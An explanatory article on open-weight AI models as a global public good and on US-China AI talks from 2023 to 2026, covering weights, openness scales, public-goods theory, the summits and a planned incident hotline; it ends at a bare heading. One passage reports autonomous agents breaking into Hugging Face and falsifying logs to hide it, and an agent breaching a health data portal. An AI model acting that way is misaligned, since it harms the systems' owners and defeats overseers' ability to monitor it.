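# Open-source AI as a global public good, and US-China cooperation on AI security

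## What open models, public goods and AI security are

Open-source AI is the common name for AI models that anyone can download and run, unlike models available only through the company that built them. *Meta Unveils New Open-Weight AI Model To Rival Chinese Competition* (AFP, 2026) described Chinese developers as the dominant players in this market over the past couple of years. The Chinese government and some writers call such models a global public good, roughly a benefit that the whole world shares, and conclude that the United States and China should cooperate on making them safe. Others want the United States to compete harder, keep powerful models out of general circulation, or work with China only on a few technical dangers. The disagreement has had practical consequences since the 2026 summits, where the two governments agreed to hold talks on AI. Understanding it requires three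 terms that people tend to use loosely: open model, public good and AI security.

### Weights, and what a download changes

A large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, produces text by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far. Software turns the input into numbers and combines them arithmetically with a very large set of stored numbers, called weights, to calculate a probability for each possible next token. The weights start out more or less random, and training adjusts them, over trillions of tokens of text, until the predictions are good. The Chinese company DeepSeek (2026) reports that its V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters (for most purposes, another word for weights) and uses 49 billion of them for any one token. Training is expensive, but the resulting weights are files that cost very little to copy.

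With a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT models or Anthropic's Claude, outsiders never get those files. A person using an app, or a program using an application programming interface (API), sends a request and gets back only the answer. The developer can therefore filter and record requests, raise the price, retire the model or close an account.

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) points out that people who download a model's weights can run it outside the developer's app or API, adapt it to new purposes and keep control of their own data. A bank, for instance, doesn't have to send its customers' records to another company. PYMNTS, in *Nvidia and Reflection Make Open Models Enterprise-Ready*, reports that Ramp, a finance-software company, and the accounting firm EY are tuning Nvidia's open models to handle financial documents. Tuning (or fine-tuning) means training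 a model a little further on one's own examples, which changes its weights.

The same freedom extends to a model's safeguards, the training and filters meant to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. Filters that run on the developer's servers do not come with the download, and a user with some skill can undo much of the safety training by training the model further. The developer also cannot recall a released model, because deleting the original files does not affect the copies people have already downloaded. In *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*, Frank acknowledges that critics raise these points but still argues for open models.

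DeepSeek offers V4 both through an API and as downloadable weights. API customers must follow the company's terms of service. People who download the weights get them under the MIT License, a very permissive software licence, and have no account that DeepSeek could close.

An open model can be free to download but expensive to run. NVIDIA (2026) lists a minimum of eight of its H100 data-centre chips, or four of the newer B200s, for Nemotron 3 Ultra, an American model released in June 2026. AFP reports Meta's claim that its Muse Spark Open, released in October 2026, will run on two high-end Apple desktop computers. Many users of open models rent computing capacity from a cloud company instead. They then depend on a provider again, though they can change providers and keep the model.

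Models at or near the highest capability of their time are usually called frontier models, and most of the very strongest remain closed. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026, closed models held the top four places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of tests, and open models held the next four.

### Degrees of openness

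Weights let a user run and change a model, but they reveal little about how the developer made it. To learn that, an outsider needs the training code and some description of the data. Developers release weights, code and information about data in different combinations, under licences that vary in strictness. In May 2026, the digital ministers of the G7 (2026), a group of large advanced economies, proposed a four-step scale of openness. Their non-binding text is meant to stop people from using "open" without saying what is open.

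| Step on the G7 scale | Code that comes with the weights | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights available | Code to run the model | Not required | Free of charge, with limits on who may use the model or for what |
| Open weights | Code to run the model | Not required | Open-source: anyone may use, inspect, modify and pass on the model |
| Open source | Code to run the model and to train it | All of it, or a detailed description of any part that the developer cannot legally or technically share | Open-source |
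| Open source with open data | Code to run the model and to train it | All of it | Open-source |

The two lower steps differ only in their licence, and a developer can move from one to the other between releases. Alibaba limited some sizes of its Qwen 2.5 model to research use in 2024, as Meinhardt and colleagues recount, then released Qwen3 in 2025 under a licence that allows broad use, modification and redistribution.

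The third step follows the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. An AI system is open source under this definition if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. To allow this, the developer has to publish the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and a description of the training data, which the OSI calls data information. The description has to be detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system", and has to list where to get any data that is public or for sale.

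The OSI does not require developers to release the training data itself. Some people in the open-source world argue that this concedes too much, because nobody can reproduce a model or examine it properly without the full data. In its answers to questions about *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, the OSI replies that the law often lets developers train on data they may not share, such as medical records, and that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Even without that requirement, few existing models met the definition when volunteers tested them. Those that passed included Pythia and OLMo, both from non-profit research groups. Meta's Llama 2, xAI's Grok and Mistral's Mixtral failed, though the press had routinely called them open source.

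DeepSeek V4 belongs on the second step. Its licence is very permissive, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* records that the company kept the same licence for the official version of V4-Pro, which replaced the April 2026 preview. However, DeepSeek says only that the data for the main phase of training came from public internet material and datasets licensed from other firms, which is too little information for anyone to build an equivalent system.

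Nemotron 3 Ultra comes closer to the third step. NVIDIA has published the weights, the full training recipe and "major portions" of the training data, and it states that it discloses every dataset. Whether this amounts to open source depends on how well the company describes the data it held back. No organisation rules on this, because the OSI reviews licences and does not certify individual models. The standard is evidently hard for commercial developers to meet. Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found none that came with the data recipe the OSI asks for.

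People often blur these distinctions. Luong (2026) notes in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, that most of the models the paper describes as open are only open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and little more. Frank thinks this hardly matters, since most users want to deploy and customise a model, not rebuild it. That seems right for questions about who can build on a model or misuse it, which depend nearly entirely on access to the weights. But the difference between open-weight and open-source matters a lot for whether outsiders can check how a model came to behave as it does.

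### Public goods

Economists call something a public good if it is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves no less of it for anyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that it is impractical to keep others from using it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* sets out both conditions. This definition is narrower than everyday usage, and being provided by a government or good for the public is not enough to meet it. A street light is a public good because the householder who pays for it cannot stop the neighbours from walking home by it, and their doing so does not dim it.

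A film in a cinema passes only the first test. One more viewer in a half-empty hall takes nothing away from the others, but the owner can turn away anyone without a ticket. Economists call this a club good. Fish in the open sea pass only the second test, because it is hard to keep boats out but each catch leaves fewer fish.

A good can also move from one category to another. Radio broadcasts were a public good until digital technology let broadcasters shut out people who had not paid. In *How to Improve the Provision of Global Public Goods*, Kaul, Conceição and colleagues therefore distinguish goods that could be public from those that are. Knowledge is non-rival by nature, but patents can restrict its use. Schools could admit only those who pay, but most states have chosen to open them to everyone.

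Markets tend to undersupply public goods. Suppose that a street light costs 150 and that each of two neighbours values it at 100. It is worth building because its combined value to them is 200. If they split the bill, each gains 100 − 75 = 25. If only one pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. Each neighbour therefore does better by refusing to pay, getting 100 rather than 25 if the other pays, and 0 rather than −50 if the other refuses. So both refuse, the light isn't built, and each ends with 0 instead of 25. Economists call this the free-rider problem, and in this form it has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Unlike in a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss, both neighbours could gain by cooperating.

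Within a country, the government can tax both neighbours and put up the light. Chin (2021) observes in *What Are Global Public Goods?* that global institutions often lack the legal authority to do anything similar, which makes the same problem harder to solve across borders.

A public good is global when its benefits cross national borders widely enough, though definitions differ on how widely. Kaul and colleagues give a strict definition, which requires the benefits to extend to all countries, people and generations. They also mention a looser one, which requires only that the good benefit more than one group of countries and not discriminate against any population group or generation. Chin's everyday example is the metric system. Nobody can stop a country from measuring in metres, and a country that does so doesn't make the metre less useful to others. Kaul and colleagues are separately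 concerned that people all over the world may be free to use a good while only a few have any say in shaping it. Goods that one company or country makes for the rest are open to that criticism.

### Safety, security and *anquan*

Engineers have traditionally used "safety" for protection against accidents and "security" for protection against people who mean harm. AI blurs this distinction because the same event can concern both. If a model helps a criminal write malicious software, a safety researcher will ask why its training did not make it refuse, and a security official will ask who the criminal was and what he attacked. Institutions also mix the terms. According to Security Management's *New International AI Safety Report Spotlights Emerging Risks*, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* came from Britain's AI Security Institute. The American government's counterpart, which tests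 AI models, uses neither word in its name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety and security, so translators have to choose an English word each time. The linguistic study *Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024) treats the English, German and Chinese words as similar but different concepts. The translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in a note that either word was possible but that "security" fitted most of the text better. Yet another Chinese white paper on "AI security", in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019), discusses Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which concern how a robot behaves and which most English speakers would consider a matter of safety.

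The Chinese word also covers more than either English one. CSET counts more than thirty "safety risks" in a Chinese standard for generative AI that it translated. Some, such as biased algorithms and leaks of personal data, would be familiar anywhere. Others concern how a model should answer questions about China's political system and history. *Anquan* is also the second half of the Chinese term for national security. According to Decoding China's *Security*, an entry in a glossary of Chinese official language, that concept includes politics, the economy and culture, and its primary goal is to protect the Communist Party's rule. An American and a Chinese official who both endorse "AI security" may therefore be thinking of somewhat different lists of risks. The part of the lists most relevant to cooperation is protection against serious harm from AI, whether from misuse, an attack or a system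 that escapes its operators' control.

### Four views and four questions

The Chinese government and writers who agree with it on this point hold that open models already serve the whole world, and that the two leading AI powers should work together to keep them safe. Others see open models as a competition the United States should try to win. Frank calls them infrastructure for American startups and research. Luong warns that American firms could lose users worldwide to cheap, open Chinese models, and with them the power to set technical standards.

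Advocates of restriction want to limit access to the most capable models because a release is permanent. This need not mean a ban. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends tiers of release, with a rigorous risk assessment to determine how open each model may be. Advocates of limited cooperation look for a short list of technical risks on which Washington and Beijing could work together without resolving their wider rivalry.

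Much of the distance between these positions comes down to four questions.

1. Do open models pass the two tests of a public good, and are their benefits global?
2. Do they make the United States and China safer, or less safe?
3. Does thinking of AI as a zero-sum race prevent the two countries from coordinating, or can rivals coordinate anyway?
4. Could either side check that the other was keeping an agreement on open models without giving its own technology away?

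## What the United States and China have agreed on AI, 2023 to 2026

None of the agreements on AI that the United States and China have reached since 2023 are binding. The record consists of declarations that many other countries also joined, each government's own summaries of meetings between the two leaders, and officials' remarks to reporters. Since September 2026, it has also included a standing dialogue and a plan for an emergency line. The two governments have described the same meetings differently, and one of the most striking commitments does not appear in any published statement.

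### Declarations and one meeting, 2023 and 2024

In November 2023 Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States and China were among the 28 countries that signed the resulting Bletchley Declaration, along with the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental, and promised to work together to identify and study shared risks. They set no rules for any model. The summit also led to the *International AI Safety Report*, a regular scientific review of the risks.

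Later that month Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed that their governments should hold talks on AI. The talks took place in Geneva in May 2024 and went badly. In a Brookings Institution commentary, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations. The United States sent technical experts, led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. The meeting was supposed to be about military uses of AI, but the discussion turned to politics and trade.

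MacCarthy and Schonander want future talks to be technical, so this explanation suits their case. Staffing is unlikely to have been the only problem. The United States had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and a delegation of Chinese engineers would probably have raised that too. Still, a team sent to discuss how models fail cannot get far if the other side lacks the expertise and instructions to answer. The two governments held no second round of talks under Biden.

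The United States and China found it easier to agree at the United Nations, where the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States drafted the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI for sustainable development, and China co-sponsored it with more than a hundred other countries. China drafted the July resolution, on helping developing countries build their own AI capacity, and the United States co-sponsored it. General Assembly resolutions are recommendations, so neither one obliged the United States or China to do anything about the other's models.

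Biden and Xi discussed AI again in Lima in November 2024, when both affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". MacCarthy and Schonander point out that neither leader made his country's restraint depend on the other's. The two sides negotiated when and where to announce the policy. Each already had its own reasons to follow it, which made the statement easy to reach but also meant that neither side gained a way to check the other's compliance.

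Contacts then became less frequent. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brought together government bodies that test AI models, started work in the same month without China. At the next big AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement, but the new Trump administration refused to.

### Beijing, May 2026

Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first American president to do so since 2017. AI had become more urgent the month before, when the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities and that the company would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart the talks.

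The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), a fact sheet dated 17 May, covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI, which the leaders had also discussed. Two days later, in response to a reporter's question about AI, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments, according to People's Daily Online's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). On the American side, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices, meant to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

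The May agreement was only an intention to talk, which officials announced orally without giving a date or an agenda. MacCarthy and Schonander worried in July that the Geneva mismatch would happen again. They mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, one of the most senior figures in the Communist Party, to a first meeting that they hoped would be technical.

### Washington, September 2026

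By September both governments had examples of the kind of incident they might need to warn each other about. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *US, China plan AI incident channel*, by the US government's international broadcaster VOA, cites both cases as reasons for the two countries to set up a channel.

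Bessent proposed a hotline when he met China's Vice Premier, He Lifeng, in New York the weekend before Xi's state visit. Tom's Hardware's *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats* describes a notification system for threats to national security. Each side would warn the other if it detected a rogue AI system anywhere in the world, or if one of its own autonomous systems had done something that looked like an attack. Without the second kind of warning, one country's automated defences might respond to an accident by the other's software and trigger a further automated response before any human could intervene.

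The same talks produced the dialogue. China's Ministry of Commerce, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, said the two men agreed to establish it within the existing consultations on economics and trade, which they lead, and held the first session at those talks. Some news reports called the November round the inaugural one, but the White House's phrase, "the next exchange", fits the Chinese account better.

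This arrangement solves half of the Geneva problem, because the two leaders of the dialogue are now of comparable rank and deal with each other regularly. However, the 2024 talks went wrong by drifting into trade, and that could happen again because both leaders are economic officials and the talks take place alongside tariff negotiations. How much of the talking technical experts do will depend on whom each side brings.

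Trump and Xi met in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Each government published its own account of the result, and ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

| | White House, 25 September | China's State Council, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
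| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI | To exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Emergency line | A bilateral communication channel for SI incidents | A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents |

The passages are so alike that the two sides probably settled the wording together. The obvious difference is what they call the technology. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's Foreign Ministry replied that it respected the American wording but continued to write "artificial intelligence". The term "SI incidents" is therefore not limited to incidents involving a future, superhuman system.

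Neither text contains a promise of restraint, and the two presidents had different expectations. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump wrote before the meeting that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". Xi spoke at the White House of a shared responsibility to keep AI under human control. Afterwards Trump said the United States would not share its advances because it was so far ahead. He also said that AI had taken up fairly little of the conversation and that most of the discussion of AI was about his new name for the technology, according to VietNamNet's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc thiết lập đường dây nóng* ("The US and China set up a hotline"), which relies on the Russian state broadcaster RT. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the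 leaders also agreed to speed up separate work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

Within days officials were disagreeing in public about where the dialogue should lead. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that it must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called a globalist scheme of control. Guo, by contrast, presents the talks in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* as a step towards governing AI worldwide, with the United Nations at the centre. The two governments can hold useful meetings without settling this disagreement, provided they keep to subjects such as accidents, which both want to avoid.

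### The incident channel

Neither government has explained what counts as an incident, and an emergency line works only if the people at each end know when to use it. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it is unclear what kind of notice each side would give the other. VietNamNet reports that neither has named the agency that will operate the line.

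The specialists VOA interviewed in October expect different thresholds for an alert. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one whenever an autonomous agent gets into websites or other online systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects alerts to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack by an AI system that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would have covered the Hugging Face break-in if the target had been Chinese, but Chan's might not have, since nobody was physically hurt and the economic damage would be debatable. A low threshold also requires each government to disclose more of its own companies' mistakes.

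Triolo also says each government would first need a domestic system that requires its big AI companies to report serious incidents, and technical staff to assess the reports, because a government can pass on only what it knows. He thinks the line could stay useful in a period of high tension if each side trusts the other to protect sensitive information.

Reporting by companies would work better for closed models than for open ones. OpenAI can, at least in principle, see what its agents are doing on its own servers. If someone downloads a model, changes it and runs it on rented computers, the developer may never learn that the model has attacked anything. The first report would have to come from the victim or the cloud provider, and it might not be clear at first which model was responsible.

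By mid-November the line was still a plan. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries "are establishing" it, according to a paraphrase in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), reporting the same speech, also describes the line as planned. On 19 November, The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* said the two sides had agreed "in principle to explore" a way of notifying each other, and that its scope and operation were unclear. That is a weaker commitment than the one in the September texts, in which they had agreed to establish a line. No public evidence suggests that either government has used it.

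### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi next met for about an hour on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the annual summit of APEC, a group of Pacific economies. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, and Beijing had threatened countermeasures.

The day before, Xi had called on the region's economies to coordinate more closely on AI and the digital economy (Stan, 2026, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*). In its written account of the meeting with Trump, Beijing asked for more coordination to manage AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control. The Straits Times notes that the account left out the chip restrictions and the wider technological rivalry.

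On 20 November, after returning from Shenzhen, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had reached an agreement on military AI, and counted it among the main achievements of Trump's trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, shows that he described the commitment in more than one way. He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes" and, in the same sentence, that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". He later said that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved.

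These versions differ widely in scope. A rule about every military decision would cover a drone that picks its own target and a missile-defence system that fires faster than a person can react. A rule about starting major operations would cover neither, and most armed forces could accept it without changing anything. The word "involved" is also unclear, since an officer who has ten seconds to approve a computer's recommendation is involved but has little control over the decision.

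No document shows which version the presidents had in mind. VOA reports that none of the written statements released after the talks included the agreement. Beijing's general wish for human control over AI is compatible with what Bessent described but doesn't confirm it. The 2024 nuclear statement was a single sentence, affirmed by both leaders, about one identifiable decision. The Shenzhen agreement is broader and, so far, is known only from one participant's account. Bessent may well have reported it accurately, but without a shared text neither country could hold the other to it.

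In the same interview he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. He did not think this rivalry affected the military agreement.

At the APEC summit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, according to VOA. He called it "almost completely good", with some bad elements, and said that "we have to watch it". Both presidents can endorse caution in these terms, but Trump ruled out the sort of global arrangement that Guo had described as the purpose of the dialogue.

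### The November session and the Miami summit

In October VOA expected the next round of the dialogue around or during the APEC summit, but nobody announced one there. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("The US-China AI dialogue takes the stage"), from a Taiwanese news group, reported that the two sides had formally confirmed 27 November as the date. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) ("What the US-China AI dialogue should discuss next"), an opinion article in the Chinese business press, still described the session as due that month. At the start of December, it remains unclear whether the two sides met on the 27th or what they may have agreed.

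Trump and Xi expect to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year. Reuters expects them to finish a set of tariff cuts and decide whether to extend the tariff truce or let it expire on 10 January 2027. Neither government has announced plans for AI at the meeting. The United States, the summit's host, had already asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on it in Miami is more likely to come from the two leaders' meeting than from the group.

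### Open models on the agenda

Before the Beijing summit, American media reported that the misuse of open-source tools by non-state actors was a possible topic. Neither the White House fact sheet nor Guo's statement confirms that the leaders discussed it. Bessent's remark about keeping models away from non-state actors comes closest, but that aim is hard to apply to open models because anyone can download them. It would require either safeguards that survive modification or a decision not to release the model.

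The AI passages in the September texts do not mention open models. Neither do the topics in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in November's AI dialogue"), which 玉渊谭天, a social-media account belonging to China's state broadcaster, published after talking to people close to the Chinese negotiators. The account listed a common way of grading risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which more countries have a say. Bessent said in his New York speech that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models "before their release".

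Testing before release matters most for open models, because their developers cannot recall them. It is also the most likely way for open models to enter the dialogue. MacCarthy and Schonander would let experts discuss how to make open models safer, but advise Washington not to press China to restrict them. Nearly all of China's models are open, and the two writers think Beijing would see such pressure as an attempt to hold back its industry on the pretext of safety. The Trump administration also encourages open models at home. Both governments therefore have reasons to leave open models off a formal agenda, even though each worries about what third parties might do with the other's models.

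## The case for open models as a global public good

Neither government has put open models on the formal agenda, but some writers want to build cooperation around them. Shao and Graylin (2026) propose that the United States and China treat AI for civilian use as a global public good and work together on its safety. Their opinion article, *Has the AI race shifted*, appeared in Fortune in August, between the Beijing and Washington summits. Grace Shao runs a newsletter about technology companies, mainly Chinese ones, and Alvin Wang Graylin is a fellow at Stanford and the Asia Society. The Chinese government also calls AI a public good, but it uses the phrase more broadly and attaches different demands to it.

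### Open against closed

Shao and Graylin argue that the real race is between open and closed models, not between the United States and China. Part of their evidence is that American businesses are divided. The closed laboratories charge a premium for access, while many other companies want cheap, capable models. They mention the chief executives who backed a call by Nvidia's Jensen Huang to support open models. *AI development should be innovative, inclusive and cooperative, not zero-sum* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports that 25 American companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM and Meta, published a letter in July asking Washington not to restrict open models.

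The division is real, though some of those companies gain from open models no matter who makes them, because Nvidia sells chips and Microsoft rents out computing capacity. The two races also overlap, since Chinese developers dominate the open market and American ones make the best-known closed models. For now, a win for open models would largely be a win for Chinese companies. An American official could agree with Shao and Graylin about open and closed models and still care which country's models the world uses.

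They next claim that open models may be no more than a few months behind closed ones and are far cheaper. This is the best-supported part of the argument, although elsewhere in the article they refer to "capability parity", which is a stronger claim. The size of the gap depends on what is tested. Their main example comes from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where DeepSeek's V4 Flash, a smaller relative of V4-Pro, scored one point below OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Each task cost 60% less on V4 Flash, even after OpenAI had cut Luna's price by 80%.

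Some American commentators attribute the low cost of Chinese models to distillation, meaning that they were trained on the outputs of American models. Shao and Graylin reply that chip restrictions forced Chinese engineers to find more efficient designs. Both explanations could be true. Distillation matters for their proposal because if cheap open models depend on learning from expensive closed ones, they could not simply replace them, and somebody would still have to pay for the closed models.

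### What a fixed job costs

Global Times (2026), a Chinese state-run newspaper, took prices from DeepSeek's and Anthropic's own lists this autumn. DeepSeek charged $3.96 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, and Anthropic charged $20 for Claude Opus 5.5, its closed flagship.

Summarizing 20,000 customer complaints in 500 tokens each would produce 10 million tokens of output, which would cost $39.60 on the open model V4 Pro and $200 on Opus 5.5. This gap is in line with China Daily's claim that Chinese open models cost roughly a fifth as much as their competitors.

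These sums leave out the text that the models read, which developers also charge for, and complaints are usually longer than their summaries. More importantly, two models can use very different numbers of tokens on the same job, especially if one reasons at length before answering. If V4 Pro needed twice as many tokens as Opus 5.5, its bill would rise to $79.20, about 40% of the Opus bill instead of 20%. If it needed five times as many, its bill would be $198, almost as much as the Opus bill. The cost per task that Shao and Graylin cite is a better measure because it accounts for differences in token use. On their figures, work that costs $100 on Luna would cost $40 on V4 Flash.

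The $3.96 is also what DeepSeek charges on its own service. Shao and Graylin respond to worries about data going to China by pointing out, correctly, that customers can keep their data in the United States by running the model themselves or using an American host. American hosts are easy to find. Global Times reports that Microsoft offers DeepSeek's R1 and that Amazon began offering GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), in October. But customers who use an American host pay that host's price, which may be higher than DeepSeek's.

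Shao and Graylin use the same hosts to show that open models make money. They say most users pay someone else to run the model because they do not want to buy and maintain their own chips. However, the money goes to whoever runs the model. A host that downloads a DeepSeek model under the MIT License owes DeepSeek nothing, so a healthy market in hosting doesn't show that the developers can afford to train the next model.

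### From cheap models to shared ones

Shao and Graylin expect both governments to keep their own national-security programmes, and propose sharing only civilian AI. The US already makes a similar distinction. Global Times reports that the Department of Homeland Security recently ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, but the order did not cover private companies. This suggests that a government can keep a rival's model out of its own offices while letting businesses decide whether to use it.

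The separation also requires keeping one's own civilian model out of a rival's armed forces. This is harder than keeping the rival's model out, and an open release makes it impossible. If a hospital can use a model to find and repair flaws in its software, military hackers can use the same weights to find flaws to exploit. Shao and Graylin might say that armies depend more on secret data and specialised systems than on a general model that everybody has. That may be true of many military uses, but they do not make this argument, and people who want to restrict powerful models would dispute it.

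They then argue that the main safety concern about open models, misuse by criminals and terrorists, makes it even more sensible for the two countries to "collaborate and embrace open-source". The case for collaborating is persuasive, because a model released in either country can be used against people in both, and neither government can deal with the other's releases alone. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University writes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that misuse by non-state actors offers the clearest opportunity for early cooperation. Xiao Qian adds that a Chinese open model helped contain the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, so each country can help the other.

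But fear of misuse is not in itself a reason to embrace open models, since two worried governments could just as well agree to release fewer of them. In *China's Open AI Models Are Advancing Its Global Soft Power*, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, tells Gardels that he is worried about the spread of open models and feels sure the Chinese are too. He wants developers to build in guardrails that users can't remove, and wants each country to tell the other before it trains something completely new at the frontier. He agrees with Shao and Graylin that both countries face the danger and should talk, but he doesn't share their enthusiasm for openness.

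Finally, Shao and Graylin hope that treating civilian AI as a common resource would calm a race that they say will cost a trillion dollars this year. The figure is based on the investment plans of seven large American technology companies. Rivalry with China explains only part of that spending, because the companies are also building data centres for paying customers. Open models need data centres too, and if they make AI cheaper, people may use it more.

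### The Chinese government's version

Beijing's argument is mainly about the rights of states, especially developing ones, whereas Shao and Graylin write about prices, companies and two governments. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. It calls for sharing AI knowledge and making the technology available to the public "under open-source terms". The same paragraph opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI, technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures", a description that would fit American chip controls. Openness is thus part of a wider demand for access that also covers hardware.

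The Initiative doesn't use the phrase "public good". That phrase came in July 2025, when the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity". *Toward a Shared Future*, from Kenya's public broadcaster KBC, quotes the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, calling AI "a global public good". These statements are about AI in general, whereas Shao and Graylin mean open models in civilian use. The official claim makes more sense as a statement of how Beijing thinks countries should treat AI than as a literal description, which would include closed models, whose developers can shut out anyone they like.

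The Action Plan is more specific about what openness would involve. It proposes cross-border open-source communities, secure platforms for them, safety guidelines, and free sharing of technical documentation. It also calls for the open flow of "non-sensitive technology resources", but doesn't specify who decides what is sensitive. Shao and Graylin would withhold military AI, but under the Action Plan's wording a government could also withhold a civilian model it judged sensitive.

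In *Full text*, the official translation of his July speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi (2026) again urged countries to "encourage open source", this time in a passage about economic growth and industrial upgrading. His list of the "international public goods" that China provides consisted of diplomatic work: the 2023 Initiative, the UN resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, two further plans for cooperation and a new international organisation. He also promised developing countries 5,000 places on training courses over five years, and offered 30 countries an AI system for weather warnings. He named no open models, and presented China's contribution to the world's AI as mostly institutions and aid.

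Xi was also more cautious than advocates of unlimited release, asking for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control. But he also opposed "overstretching the national security concept", which most listeners took as criticism of the United States. The two demands are compatible in principle, but they leave each government to decide where reasonable caution becomes overstretching.

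Later in the year, Xi proposed an open-source AI community and a shared cloud platform at a New Delhi summit of BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The Daily Jagran (2026), an Indian newspaper, presents the plan as an alternative to costly or proprietary Western systems. A shared cloud would help countries that have free access to a model's weights but lack the chips to run it.

The other big difference from Shao and Graylin is sovereignty, which they barely mention. Open models suit governments that want to avoid depending on foreigners. Gardels reports a talk in Los Angeles by Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has worked at Google and the Chinese company Baidu. Ng said that many governments felt a more urgent need for their own supply of AI after the White House temporarily cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5. Once they have the weights, he said, "no one can take it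 away from them". This may be the strongest practical argument for treating open models as a global public good, and it applies to American and Chinese models alike.

Sovereignty can also conflict with openness. The 2023 Initiative says that suppliers must strictly obey the laws of each country in which they provide AI. A company can adapt a closed model's service to each country, but it loses that control when it publishes the weights, and a government that bans an open model cannot easily stop its citizens from copying it. In *Seizing the window for China-U.S. AI cooperation*, an article for a state magazine, the Beijing law professor Xiao Junyong (2026) calls for the two countries to cooperate on open-source ecosystems and public goods "while respecting each other's sovereignty and development path", but he does not discuss this tension.

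### The World AI Cooperation Organization

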